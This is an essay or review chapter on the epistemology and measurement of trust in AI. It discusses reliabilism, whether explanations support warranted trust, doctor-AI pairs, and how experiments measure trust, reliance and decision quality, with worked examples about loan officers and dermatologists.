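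Much of this evidence is what Jacovi and colleagues would call extrinsic. In a later chapter, Durán describes the account as externalist because the justification comes from outside the algorithm. Kästner and colleagues' internalism rests on a different contrast, which is whether the person has access to her reasons. The difference matters for the loan officer whose confidence rises and falls with the model's accuracy although she cannot say why. Under Goldman's original theory, she would be justified if her hunches are a reliable process. Durán and Formanek also want anyone who relies on a procedure for checking a simulation to have reasons for thinking that the procedure works.

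Durán and Formanek have a good reason for this extra demand. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing households at random. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, the results are worthless, even if everything else works. Each reliable process therefore depends on others, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of dependence ends.

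This admission weakens one of the arguments for preferring reliabilism to transparency. Durán and Jongsma object that the programs that make an opaque system understandable are often opaque themselves, so each would need another program to verify it. Their own indicators face a similar regress. In both cases people stop at something they can check well enough, which for a bank might be a count of repaid loans. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, also note that Durán and Jongsma seem to contradict themselves, saying that reliabilism does not require transparency but elsewhere calling transparency necessary for establishing that a black-box algorithm is reliable.

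### What reliability leaves out

Reliability is an average, so it can hide the errors that matter most. Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs have scientific value more often than not, and they ask whether doctors may keep relying on such a system after it has told a patient with cancer that he is healthy. Suppose two programs each diagnose 990 of 1,000 patients correctly. The first program's ten errors are all false alarms, which a second scan corrects, while the second's are all missed cancers. The programs are equally reliable, but a hospital that considered the consequences would trust the first more. A contract could account for this difference by setting a separate limit on missed cancers. Doctors could then also judge whether to keep relying on a system after it misses a cancer, because a single miss need not break a promise to miss no more than one in a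 thousand.

It is also unclear how much evidence is enough. Durán and Pozzi warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which the indicators that happen to be available have too much influence on the verdict. For example, a vendor may have excellent validation results and nothing else. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply that the list of indicators is open and has no fixed ranking, and they welcome one critic's suggestion to add measures of the uncertainty in a system's output. This flexibility is sensible, but it leaves a doctor without guidance when the indicators disagree. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and at a hospital in Copenhagen, so a doctor in a third city would have had to decide which record to go by.

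Even a reliable system does not justify believing every one of its outputs, because the user may know something that counts against a particular one. The dog trainer who saw a classifier label a husky as a wolf was in this position. Petrolo and colleagues compare trust based on test results alone to frequentist statistics, which treats probability as a frequency over many trials. Trust that also draws on what the user already believes resembles Bayesian statistics, which updates a starting belief in the light of new evidence:

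P(wolf | label) = P(label | wolf) × P(wolf) / P(label)

Petrolo and colleagues give no figures, so suppose that the classifier labels 95 of 100 wolves and 10 of 100 huskies "wolf". Someone who cannot tell the animals apart, and thinks both equally likely, should be about 90 per cent sure that an animal labelled "wolf" is a wolf. The trainer has looked at the photograph and thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that it shows a wolf. After seeing the label, she should raise this to about 9 per cent and still reject the label.

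Véliz and colleagues point out that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable over time. They imagine one that rates how serious a patient's cancer is. When a scan is unclear, it rightly gives the most serious rating to patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the ratings haven't changed, so surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused harm. The patients recover, which makes the surgery look like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment, and that reliabilism's indicators would miss it. Since the list of indicators is open, a reliabilist can add randomised trials to it. But the example shows that a record of good outcomes can mislead if nobody knows what would have happened without the treatment.

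People can also have good grounds for believing an output without having good grounds for acting on it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the algorithm and are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability can justify the belief but not the treatment. Véliz and colleagues accept the distinction but doubt that it is always clear in practice, since even a diagnosis can contain a view of what counts as a healthy body. A program that recommends chemotherapy may include a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. If neither doctor nor patient can see that judgement, they cannot question it. An accuracy figure does not help them, because the patient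 has not said what she wants the treatment to achieve.

### How evidence reaches the user

Good grounds for trust can exist in a vendor's files without affecting what any user believes. The trustworthiness assessment model, by Schlicker, Langer and colleagues, describes how a system's actual trustworthiness relates to the trustworthiness people perceive. People cannot observe the actual trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, such as an error rate, a certificate or the look of a screen. An accurate judgement requires cues that are relevant, meaning they indicate how trustworthy the system is, and available to the user. The user must also notice the cues and use them correctly.

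A bank's scoring model may do much worse with self-employed applicants than with salaried ones. The vendor tests it on each group separately and finds that it is right about only 65 of every 100 self-employed people, which is a relevant cue. But if the vendor reports this figure only on page 40 of a technical report that the bank keeps in its legal department, the cue is not available to the employee who uses the score. The bank can make it available by displaying a note beside the score whenever the applicant is self-employed.

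An officer with forty files a day may never look at the note. If she notices it, she can still misread it. She might think "65% accurate for self-employed applicants" means that this applicant has a 65% chance of repaying, or that 65 is a pass mark. If she understands that the model is wrong about roughly one in three self-employed applicants, she trusts it less for this group and looks for other evidence before deciding.

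Losses at each step add up. Suppose a vendor sends its model's error rate to every bank, and 80 per cent of officers work at a bank that displays it. Half of those officers notice it, and three quarters of those who notice it interpret it correctly. Only 30 of every 100 officers then form the right view of the model (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3), even though the vendor tested it properly and published the result. The remedy depends on where the loss occurs. Training officers to interpret error rates won't help at a bank that doesn't display them, and a larger note won't help officers who misunderstand percentages.

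A polished interface can shape trust in an AI more than a good test does because everyone notices it, even though it is barely relevant to whether the AI deserves trust. An error rate is relevant as long as the vendor repeats the test and the bank updates the note that reports the rate. Under those conditions, a bank officer who uses the error rate correctly has good grounds for trusting the AI.

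The applicant from the overcharged district also has good reason to doubt anything the bank publishes about its own fairness. Suppose the bank publishes figures showing that its new model charges people there the same rates as similar borrowers elsewhere. The figures are relevant, available and hard to miss, but he would probably give them more weight if they came from a regulator or a tenants' group with access to the bank's records.

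## How are explanations supposed to support trust?

A bank that wants people to trust its scoring model can show them explanations as well as test results. Kästner and colleagues call the assumption behind this the explainability-trust hypothesis: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system, such as a loan applicant or the officer who handles the application. The hypothesis is intuitively appealing because an officer who sees that the model's reasoning matches her own has grounds to trust its score.

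### Bold and cautious versions

Kästner and colleagues quote a dozen papers that assert outright a link between explanations and trust, and five that are more careful. In the first group, Gilpin and colleagues (2018) write: "In order for humans to trust black-box methods, we need explainability". Cai and colleagues (2019) write only that some explanations "could help establish a more appropriate level of trust".

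The bold version is false as a description of how people behave, since an applicant can trust a bank's model because he likes the bank's website. It makes more sense as the claim that nobody has good grounds for trusting a black box, a system whose workings people cannot follow. Philosophers disagree about this. *Trust, Explainability and AI* (Baron 2025) accepts that some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability, but argues that the kinds appropriate for AI do not. Ning Fan replied that opacity disqualifies a system as an object of trust. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson 2025) defends Baron's view that people can appropriately trust a system they cannot explain if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning enough past cases to generalise from. Anyone who thinks a good record can justify belief in an opaque climate simulation should side with Baron. Even on his view, explanations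 could still help people who do not need them.

In the cautious version, explanations are not necessary, but any that are given must lower trust in a bad model as well as raise it in a good one.

Someone who receives an explanation may not trust the system any more than before. Kästner and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- Her trust may already be as high as it can go. Some people start with very high trust in automated systems.
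- The explanation may reveal a fault. Developers often use explanations to look for faults, so users will sometimes find them too.
- She may not understand the explanation, or may be unable to use it to judge the system. Many methods produce explanations that are too technical for laypeople.

Experiments have found explanations that left trust unchanged or reduced it. This might happen because the explanation reveals a problem with the model, because trust is already at its maximum, or because the explanation itself is defective, but Kästner and colleagues say that researchers still have to find out whether these reasons are the cause. The first two are not clearly defects in the explanation. An officer who trusts a model less after seeing that it penalises people for their postcode has learned something useful. Someone who already trusts a model completely may badly need an explanation if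 the model does not deserve that much trust.

### A goal that includes distrust

Jacovi and colleagues revise the usual goal of XAI to take this into account. In their version, explanations can make an AI more trustworthy, increase a user's trust in a trustworthy AI, or increase her distrust of an untrustworthy one. Each aim concerns a stated contract, and any resulting trust or distrust must be warranted.

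Suppose the contract is that the model will not use an applicant's postcode. A faithful explanation that lists every factor behind a score, and doesn't include the postcode, should increase the officer's trust. One that shows the postcode adding ten points to an applicant's risk should increase her distrust. Both help her judge whether the model keeps to the contract. An explanation that describes only the effect of income, however clear, doesn't help her do this because it doesn't show whether the model uses the postcode.

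The contract therefore determines which kind of explanation is useful. Jacovi and colleagues point out that counting the neurons responsible for a prediction may be relevant to a contract about sustainability, but probably not to one about making a system accessible to everyone. They also match methods of explanation and analysis to the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI. For transparency, they list several methods, including saliency maps, influence functions and counterfactuals. For a high level of accuracy, which is probably the contract users care about most, they list no such method, only model cards, which report a model's test results.

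It is less obvious how an explanation could make an AI more trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an explanation creates a capability by revealing signals in the AI's reasoning. For example, an officer might learn that a model is usually right about one group and usually wrong about another. Ferrario and Loi object that this knowledge can improve the officer's decisions but does not make the model more accurate. They conclude that it is no longer clear whether people are supposed to trust the model itself or the model as a particular person uses it.

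### Reading an explanation is a way of checking

Ferrario and Loi think that explanations do not support a user's trust in an AI. They start from the view, shared by several other philosophers, that to trust someone is to rely on them without monitoring them. Monitoring someone means checking whether they have done what you relied on them to do. Onora O'Neill drew on a similar idea in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, when she warned against trying to rebuild public trust through ever tighter institutional control, which expresses a lack of trust.

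The argument has four premises:

1. To trust an AI fully is to believe that it is trustworthy and, because of that belief, to rely on it with little or no monitoring.
2. Explanations therefore support a user's trust only if they justify her belief that the AI is reliable, and this belief gives her good reason to monitor it less than she would have done without them.
3. People can establish that an AI is reliable without explanations.
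4. Reading an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is itself a form of monitoring.

They conclude that explanations do not support the user's trust in the AI.

The words "because of that belief" exclude a physician who has read in a journal that an AI did well in tests, and who wants to check its outputs but is not free to. His good opinion of the AI is not why he doesn't monitor it. Ferrario and Loi also refuse to count explainability as one of the contracts that a trustworthy AI must keep, because explanations would then contribute to trustworthiness by definition.

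They support the claim that people can establish reliability without explanations by pointing to the tests developers already run. They think it would be unjustified to trust an explainable model tested on limited data more than an opaque one that had succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases.

Ferrario and Loi think explanations help with monitoring in a clinic mainly by helping a doctor decide whether a suspicious output is an error. The doctor also monitors the AI in ways that don't involve explanations, such as discussing an output with colleagues or checking the quality of the data. An explanation does not make any of this unnecessary. Ferrario and Loi admit that some doctors may monitor less when given explanations, but would call those doctors misguided if the explanations do not justify it.

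The weakest part of the argument is the step from "people can do without explanations" to "explanations do not help". Explanations could be unnecessary and still be evidence of reliability, just as a fingerprint is evidence against a burglar even when camera footage is enough to convict him. Ferrario and Loi therefore need the stronger claim that explanations are not evidence of reliability at all, which they make when they write that representing an algorithm's reliability "is not what explainability does". This claim is plausible for explanations of single outputs, because an officer could read twenty sensible explanations in a row from a model that was wrong about a third of its applicants. It is less plausible for an account of how the whole model works, which is relevant to every case.

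### Four physicians

Ferrario and Loi illustrate their view with four physicians who use a medical AI. The physicians differ in whether they have a justified and warranted belief that the AI is trustworthy, and in how much they monitor it.

| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified and warranted belief** | The trained physician trusts the AI fully | The careful physician believes in the AI but does not trust it fully |
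| **No such belief** | The enthusiast trusts the AI without good grounds | The sceptic has little or no trust |

The trained physician has used the AI many times, learned the patterns in its errors, and discussed its internal logic at length with the engineers who designed it. If this is why he has stopped checking its outputs, his trust is the ideal kind. The enthusiast checks just as little, but only because colleagues recommended the AI in passing or because it is easy to use. Someone watching the two at work might not be able to tell them apart.

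The sceptic started his job a few days ago and has never used the AI. He checks everything and may ask other physicians for their opinion, which is sensible given how little he knows about the AI. The careful physician also checks a lot, but because he thinks the AI does what its makers promise as long as someone skilled is there to catch its obvious errors.

Two of these cases support the argument less well than they seem to. The trained physician discussed the AI's internal logic with its engineers, which is a way of getting an explanation, so explanations appear to have contributed to his trust. Ferrario and Loi also accept that explanations may help physicians build a mental picture of an AI before they use it with patients. They could answer that the trained physician's knowledge of the AI's errors justifies his trust and the conversations add nothing, but they credit both when they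 describe the case. The careful physician's belief is about the AI under supervision, so he considers the combination of the AI and someone like himself trustworthy.

### Trusting the doctor and the AI together

Ferrario and Loi develop this idea by considering an AI together with its user, a pair they call the AI-user dyad. In most settings an AI does not decide alone, so people can ask how reliable it is in the hands of a particular user. Someone other than the user, such as a patient, then trusts the pair.

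Their example is an experienced dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a patient's skin lesion is cancer. He is tempted to ignore the AI, but hesitates because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. He then looks at a saliency map, which highlights pixels well away from the lesion. He thinks these pixels are very unlikely to be related to the disease, so he follows his own judgement. The explanation has led him to monitor the AI more closely, and if he is right, the patient gets a better diagnosis from the pair than from the AI alone.

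Whether explanations make the dermatologist and the AI more accurate together depends on how often they lead the dermatologist to overrule the AI correctly and how often wrongly. Ferrario and Loi give no figures, so suppose the AI is right about 90 of 100 lesions and the dermatologist about 82. They agree on 80 lesions and are both right about 76 of those. Of the 20 on which they disagree, the AI is right about 14 and the dermatologist about 6.

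| What the dermatologist does when they disagree | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows his own judgement | 82 |
| Always follows the AI | 90 |
| Overrules 5 of the AI's 6 errors and 2 of its 14 correct answers | 93 |
| Overrules 5 of the AI's 6 errors and 8 of its 14 correct answers | 87 |

Explanations make the pair better than either of them alone if they help him distinguish the AI's errors from its correct answers. If they merely make him readier to overrule the AI, he could easily do so too often, and the pair will do worse than the AI alone. For instance, he might overrule the AI because the highlighted pixels showed sun-damaged skin, but such skin is a sign of higher risk, so the AI might have been right to use them. He also has no particular reason to consult the map on the four lesions that both get wrong, because he and the AI agree on them.

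The philosopher Ramón Alvarado doubts that physicians can detect an AI's errors. Ferrario and Loi accept that explanations make a physician and an AI more reliable as a pair only to the extent that they help the physician detect those errors. Their claim that explanations make the pair more reliable is therefore a hypothesis, which they propose to test by measuring how accurately people decide when they use explanations.

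They also argue that patients can treat explainability as a rough sign that a pair is reliable, since better evidence is hard to get. Testing a pair takes much more work than testing an algorithm, and hospitals are unlikely to publish the results because they would stigmatise doctors who did badly. But explainability is a weak reason for a patient to trust the pair. She may know that the hospital's software produces saliency maps without knowing whether her doctor ever opens them, or whether they improve his decisions when he does.

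### Trust that depends on someone else's doubt

For patients to trust medical AI, they have to trust doctors not to trust it completely. This seems paradoxical, but the patient and the doctor are trusting different things. The patient trusts the doctor and the AI as a pair, so she has little need to check the diagnosis herself. She has good reason to trust the pair partly because the doctor does not fully trust the AI and checks its outputs. If she learned that he accepted every output without checking it, she should trust the pair less, unless the AI was so accurate that his checks would only make the diagnoses worse.

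Cheon (2025) divides the benefits of explicability (explainability) along similar lines. Explicability gives the people who receive algorithmic decisions warranted trust in those decisions, and gives the people who make them autonomy. A loan officer with a good explanation can disagree with the model for a reason, and the applicant benefits from the officer's ability to do so.

The patient still needs some assurance that her doctor checks the AI. Ferrario and Loi suggest new institutions to audit AI-user pairs, but ask whether so much control is compatible with a high level of public trust. O'Neill's warning need not apply here. An inspector who checks the pair saves the patient from checking it herself, just as the doctor saves her from checking the AI. She may see the inspections as a sign that something is wrong, but they would give her better grounds for trust.

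### Can people trust what they check?

The argument against explanations depends on trust being incompatible with monitoring, which not everyone accepts. Mayer and colleagues, for example, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor the other party. How much people monitor also depends on other things, such as the stakes and the cost of checking. A loan officer has reason to check a score if

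*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the score is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* is the loss it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose the officer thinks the model is wrong about 5 applicants in 100, a check catches half of its errors, and each error costs the bank 2,000 euros. Checking a score then saves 50 euros on average, so she should not check if it takes an hour and costs 60 euros. But if an explanation cuts that to ten minutes and 10 euros, she should check every score. If less monitoring means more trust, her trust has fallen because checking became cheaper, even though her opinion of the model has not changed. It seems more natural to say that she trusts the model as much as before and now has a better tool.

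Ferrario and Loi could reply that she has become like their careful physician, who keeps his belief but lacks full trust. The disagreement would then be largely about the word "trust", and their practical point doesn't depend on that word. An explanation is useful because it helps officers check a score, so a vendor should not tell a bank that its officers can stop checking because each score now comes with an explanation.

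They also consider the objection that checking now can justify trust later. An officer who examines the model's first 200 scores and finds nothing wrong seems entitled to check fewer of the next 200. They reply that monitoring cannot retrospectively increase trust in the cases that were monitored, and that explanations can increase trust in future cases only if developers have used them to make the AI more reliable and independent tests have confirmed the improvement.

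This reply is too strict. Checking a model can show that it was already reliable, which is a reason to trust it more even though nobody has improved it. Tests usually show this better than explanations do, but they may take longer. The bank will not know for years which of the 200 borrowers will repay. Within a week, the officer can use explanations to find out whether the scores depend on debts and late payments or on something irrelevant. This is weaker evidence than repayment records, but she can get it before she has to decide.

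Kearns suggests another way explanations could reduce monitoring. He agrees that trust and verification are alternatives, and cites the cybersecurity slogan "never trust, always verify", but thinks nobody could live by it. People eat sausages, for instance, without knowing how the butcher made them. He thinks trusting someone means no longer questioning them within a certain context, and that explanations of an AI can help define that context. For example, an officer might learn from an explanation that a model relies heavily on payslips, which self-employed people do not have. If the model had done well with salaried applicants, she could then stop checking their scores and concentrate on the self-employed.

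However, trust can make people stop reading explanations. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* extends Ferrario and Loi's argument to the question of whether explanations are still useful once a decision-maker trusts the AI. She has to think critically about an explanation to use it well, but she cannot do so while she trusts the AI in the sense the paper borrows from Nguyen, which requires putting questions about its reliability out of her mind. If explanations made the dermatologist trust the AI without question, he would no longer look at the saliency map that could have shown him its mistake.

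The paper suggests dividing the two attitudes between different people, as happens when a patient trusts and her doctor checks. It also notes that explanations can still help trace the cause of a malfunction afterwards. Another remedy would be to have something other than doubt prompt the checking. The dermatologist consulted the map because he had formed his own opinion and it differed from the AI's. A hospital could require doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer, and to read the explanation whenever the two differ.

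### Faults that tests miss

Explanations would also matter more if they could reveal faults that tests had missed. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes how Tesla's driving software mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down in the middle of the highway. A million test images would not have revealed the mistake if none of them showed a moon low over the road. Engineers who knew that the software treated any round orange light in that position as a traffic light could have predicted it. But Buijsman adds that people generally find such mistakes only through extensive testing, because the systems are not explainable enough for anyone to predict them.

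Ferrario and Loi accept that explanations can help developers find faults. They imagine a patient who learns that developers examined an AI with explainability methods before the hospital started using it, and takes this as a reason to trust it. They argue that the finished AI's reliability is what justifies her trust, and that testers can assess this without explanations. A doctor who cares only about the AI's accuracy has no reason to care how its developers found the bugs. Ferrario and Loi call the contribution of explanations in such cases "indirect and inessential".

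They are right that the doctor does not need to see the explanations, but explanations can still help indirectly. If an explanation reveals a fault, the developers fix it, and tests confirm that the AI has improved, then the explanation has helped to produce both a better AI and warranted trust in it. This is one way to achieve the first goal that Jacovi and colleagues set for XAI, making the AI more trustworthy. It suggests that explanations may often do more good when developers use them than when users do.

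Tests are also probably not always the better evidence. Suppose a bank promises that its model will not use applicants' surnames. The bank could change the surnames on 1,000 applications and find that no score changes. By the usual rule of thumb, surnames could still affect up to 3 scores in 1,000. If the model is a decision tree with fifteen questions, none of them about surnames, an officer can confirm by reading it once that surnames affect no applicant's score. The tree might still use something that differs between ethnic groups, such as postcode, so the bank would also have to compare results for each group. Ferrario and Loi's argument is therefore strongest for contracts about accuracy and weakest for contracts about what a system takes into account. An approximate explanation of an opaque model would not show that the bank had kept its promise, though, because it could omit surnames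 even if the model used them.

### Beyond the accuracy of the AI

Some philosophers go further than Ferrario and Loi and argue that only reliability matters. Alex London points out that doctors have often used effective treatments without understanding why they worked, and sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. If a hospital chose a less accurate AI because it was easier to explain, some patients would go undiagnosed.

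Buijsman replies that an AI's accuracy is a poor guide to the results when a person makes the final decision. The results match the AI's accuracy only if people follow it when it is right, and exceed it only if they also correct it when it is wrong. In experiments, people often fail at this, and a more accurate AI does not always lead to better decisions. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want explanations. This supports evaluating the person and the AI together, but it does not show that explanations improve their joint decisions, and Buijsman concedes that current explanations typically fall short.

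He therefore proposes requiring instead that people be able to explain the decision, even if nobody can explain the AI. They should avoid uses in which the AI largely replaces human decision-making and leaves a person to check its outputs. For example, a loan officer might let an opaque model suggest which documents to examine, then refuse an applicant because his debts are too high. She can give him that reason without mentioning the model.

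This requirement could make decisions less accurate. In the example with 100 lesions, the dermatologist diagnosed 93 correctly, partly by deferring to the AI on 12 that he would have got wrong. He could explain those 12 diagnoses to his patients if a second look gave him his own reasons for changing his mind. Otherwise, he would have to choose between the diagnosis that was more likely to be right and the one he could explain.

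## How can a study tell whether people trust an AI, and whether they should?

Experiments can test whether explanations help dermatologists catch an AI's errors or only make them more willing to overrule it, but the answer can depend on what the experimenters measure. For example, a bank could ask its loan officers how much they trust its scoring model, count how often they follow it, or time how long they spend checking it, and these measures may lead to different conclusions.

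### Asking people

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Questionnaires fit the definition of trust as an attitude. Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote the most popular one in 2000 for automation, and Peters and Visser cite it as evidence that trust and distrust are separate. Researchers adapt it by changing "the system is dependable" to "the artificial intelligence is dependable", and rarely check whether the new version still measures the same thing.

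Scharowski and colleagues tested this questionnaire on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then rated the AI. Here too, a model with two factors fitted the answers better than a model with one.

Combining trust and distrust in a single score can make mixed feelings look like no opinion. Suppose an officer is both impressed by an AI and wary of it, so she gives all seven trust items 6 out of 7 and all five distrust items 6 as well. If researchers reverse her distrust answers (turning each 6 into a 2) and average all twelve items, she scores 4.3. A colleague with no opinion, who ticks 4 throughout, scores 4.0.

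It is also unclear what a trust score means. In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) ask how a 5 on a seven-point scale differs from a 6. They also doubt that a given score for a self-driving car means the same thing when a failure would cause a delay as when it would kill a passenger. Nobody can say whether a 5 is too much trust in a model that is right about 80 applicants in 100. One remedy is to ask the officer how many of the next 100 applicants she expects the model to get right. Her answer is on the same scale as the model's accuracy, but it measures only what she believes about the model, not whether she accepts the risk.

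People's questionnaire answers also predict their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores explained about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

### Watching what they do

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What people say about their attitude | Whether they act on it |
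| Willingness to delegate | Whether they would let the AI decide before seeing its answer | Other reasons to delegate, such as a heavy workload |
| Agreement with advice | How often their final answer matches the AI's | Whether they would have given that answer anyway |
| Switching after advice | How often they give up their own answer for the AI's | Whether they were right to switch |
| Time spent checking | How much they monitor the AI | Whether a long check reflects doubt or confusion |
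| Simulatability | Whether they can predict the AI's output | Whether they trust it, and whether the output is right |

Delegation comes closest to trust as Jacovi and colleagues define it, because the officer accepts the outcome before she knows what it is. But some studies, such as *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), measure only people's stated willingness to rely on a system for later tasks. An officer may say she would delegate and then hesitate when a real applicant is waiting.

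Agreement and switching are easy to confuse. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the AI's / all decisions

switch fraction = decisions the user changed to match the AI's / decisions on which they first disagreed

Suppose an officer and a model independently reach the same verdict on 85 of 100 applicants, and she switches to the model's verdict on 3 of the other 15. Her agreement fraction of 88 per cent makes her look obedient, but her switch fraction is only 20 per cent because she usually keeps her own view when they disagree.

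Simulatability tests whether users can anticipate what the AI will do, which Jacovi and colleagues consider the goal of trust. They point out that it assumes trust exists without showing that it does. Users can also score highly without understanding the model. If a model approves 90 of every 100 applicants, an officer who always predicts approval will be right 90 per cent of the time. A study should compare her score with the score from always predicting approval, and ask her which approvals she thinks are mistakes.

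Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, note that trust rises and falls as people use a system, so researchers may need to measure it before, during and after use. If an officer is asked on her first morning with a system how much she trusts it, her answer mostly reflects what she already thought about computers.

### Something to lose

Jacovi and colleagues object to experiments that give people a trivial task and ask whether they trust the model. If a participant is already confident of the answer, she doesn't depend on the model and its mistakes cannot hurt her, so by their definition there is no trust to measure.

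They illustrate the problem with ERASER, a collection of datasets for testing methods that explain language-processing models. They sort the datasets by how much effort the task would take a person and how serious a mistake would be. They estimate effort roughly by the average length of the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and separate low effort from high at about 774 tokens, or a few minutes' reading. The dataset with the shortest texts, e-SNLI, averages 16 tokens, and its task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its designers wanted to test a linguistic skill, and a wrong answer does no harm.

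Only two or three of the tasks demand enough effort and have serious enough consequences. The clearest case is Evidence Inference, in which the reader has to work out from a clinical trial report whether a treatment significantly raised or lowered some outcome, or had no significant effect on it. The reports average 4,761 tokens. A doctor with no time to read one might depend on a model to do this, and a mistake could harm her patient.

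Length is a crude measure of dependence, since someone can glance at a photograph of a mushroom and still need help deciding whether it is safe to eat. Jacovi and colleagues accept that easy tasks may require trust when the stakes are high. A more serious problem is that the stakes depend on who does the task. A student who earns a few euros by answering questions about clinical trials puts no patient at risk, even if the dataset meets both thresholds.

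Paying participants for correct answers can give them a small risk of their own. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI's help, and paid them 12 cents extra for each correct answer. With 16 reviews, a participant who got everything wrong missed out on 1.92 euros. This technically counts as a risk under the definition, so these participants could trust the AI, but their behaviour with 12 cents at stake is weak evidence of how a loan officer behaves with 20,000 euros at stake. The experiment is also typical in using lay participants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis, found that 20 of 22 studies did so, and that about half of the 22 acknowledged this as a limitation.

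A study in which participants have nothing at stake can still show what they believe about a system and whether they follow it. Researchers should report those results as beliefs and reliance, and use the word "trust" only for studies in which participants could lose something they care about.

### Changing the system and measuring again

Even with real stakes, measuring trust once cannot show whether the system's trustworthiness caused it, which is what makes trust warranted. Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose a test with three steps:

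1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by handicapping it, improving it, or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The size of the change in the officers' trust indicates how far that trust was warranted. Suppose they expect a model to be right about 80 of every 100 applicants, and it is. The researchers then replace it with one that is right about 60, and leave the screen as it was. If the officers now expect 60, their trust has fallen by as much as the model's accuracy. If they expect 70, it has fallen by half as much, and if they still expect 80, it has not fallen at all.

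The test should also include officers whose model stays the same, because trust can change as people get tired or become used to a system. The researchers should check that trust rose or fell with the model's accuracy.

A result of no change is the hardest to interpret, because the officers may have had no way to notice that the model was worse. Loans take years to default, so in a two-hour experiment without feedback even a very careful officer would see only plausible scores. Feedback helps, but it has to cover enough cases. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time will still get eight or more of ten applicants right in about one experiment in six, and an officer who saw that would have no reason to lower her opinion. Over 100 applicants, the two models would be very unlikely to look alike.

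If the officers saw plenty of errors and their trust stayed the same, that trust probably rests on something other than the model's performance, such as the screen. If they had no chance to see any errors, the test reveals little about how they judge evidence, but it does show that their trust in this setting would not respond to a decline in performance. The bank needs to know this, and can fix it by showing the officers regular test results. Researchers can separate the two explanations by repeating the experiment with an accurate note about the new error rate beside each score. If trust falls only when the note is there, the officers can use the evidence but were not getting it.

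The officers' trust might also be based on a report of a sound test they read before the change. To find out, researchers could give two groups different models from the start, each with an honest test report. If the group with the better model trusts its model more, the report has made people's trust depend on how trustworthy the model is.

A change in trust can mislead too. If the weakened model is also slower or produces stranger explanations, people may be reacting to the speed or the explanations. The test also conflicts with the demand for real risk, since no bank should secretly give its officers a bad model to use on real applicants. Using old applications with known outcomes avoids the harm but removes most of the risk. Researchers can avoid this conflict by improving the model instead, which Jacovi and colleagues' second step allows. A bank about to install a better model could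 measure its officers' trust before and after the switch, giving them honest feedback in both periods but not telling them when the switch happens.

### A hundred decisions with and without explanations

Many experiments measure the quality of people's decisions instead of their trust. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that an explanation can raise accuracy simply by making people follow more of the AI's advice.

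Suppose users answer 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI that is right on 80. Because each question has only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follow right advice (80 cases) | 74, or 92.5% | 78, or 97.5% |
| Follow wrong advice (20 cases) | 16, or 80% | 19, or 95% |
| Gap between these rates | 12.5 points | 2.5 points |
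| Right final answers | 74 + 4 = 78 | 78 + 1 = 79 |

Accuracy rose by one answer in 100, because users gained four correct answers by following more of the right advice and lost three by following more of the wrong advice. They also became much worse at treating right and wrong advice differently. The explanations would look like a small success if a paper reported only accuracy, and like a failure if it reported only overreliance.

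*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how the amount of advice people follow limits how accurate they can be. Without explanations, users followed 90 recommendations and rejected 10. They would have scored 90 if all 10 had been errors and 70 if all 10 had been right. Rejecting 10 at random would have given them about 74, so their score of 78 reflects some ability to spot errors. With explanations, they rejected only 3 recommendations and scored 79, barely better than the 78.2 or so they would have scored by rejecting 3 at random. As people follow more advice, their accuracy must approach the AI's own, regardless of how well they understand it.

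Always following the AI would have given 80, better than either result. Rejecting a recommendation on a yes-or-no question improves expected accuracy only if the AI is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. The users were right in 4 of their 10 rejections when they saw no explanations, and in 1 of 3 when they saw them.

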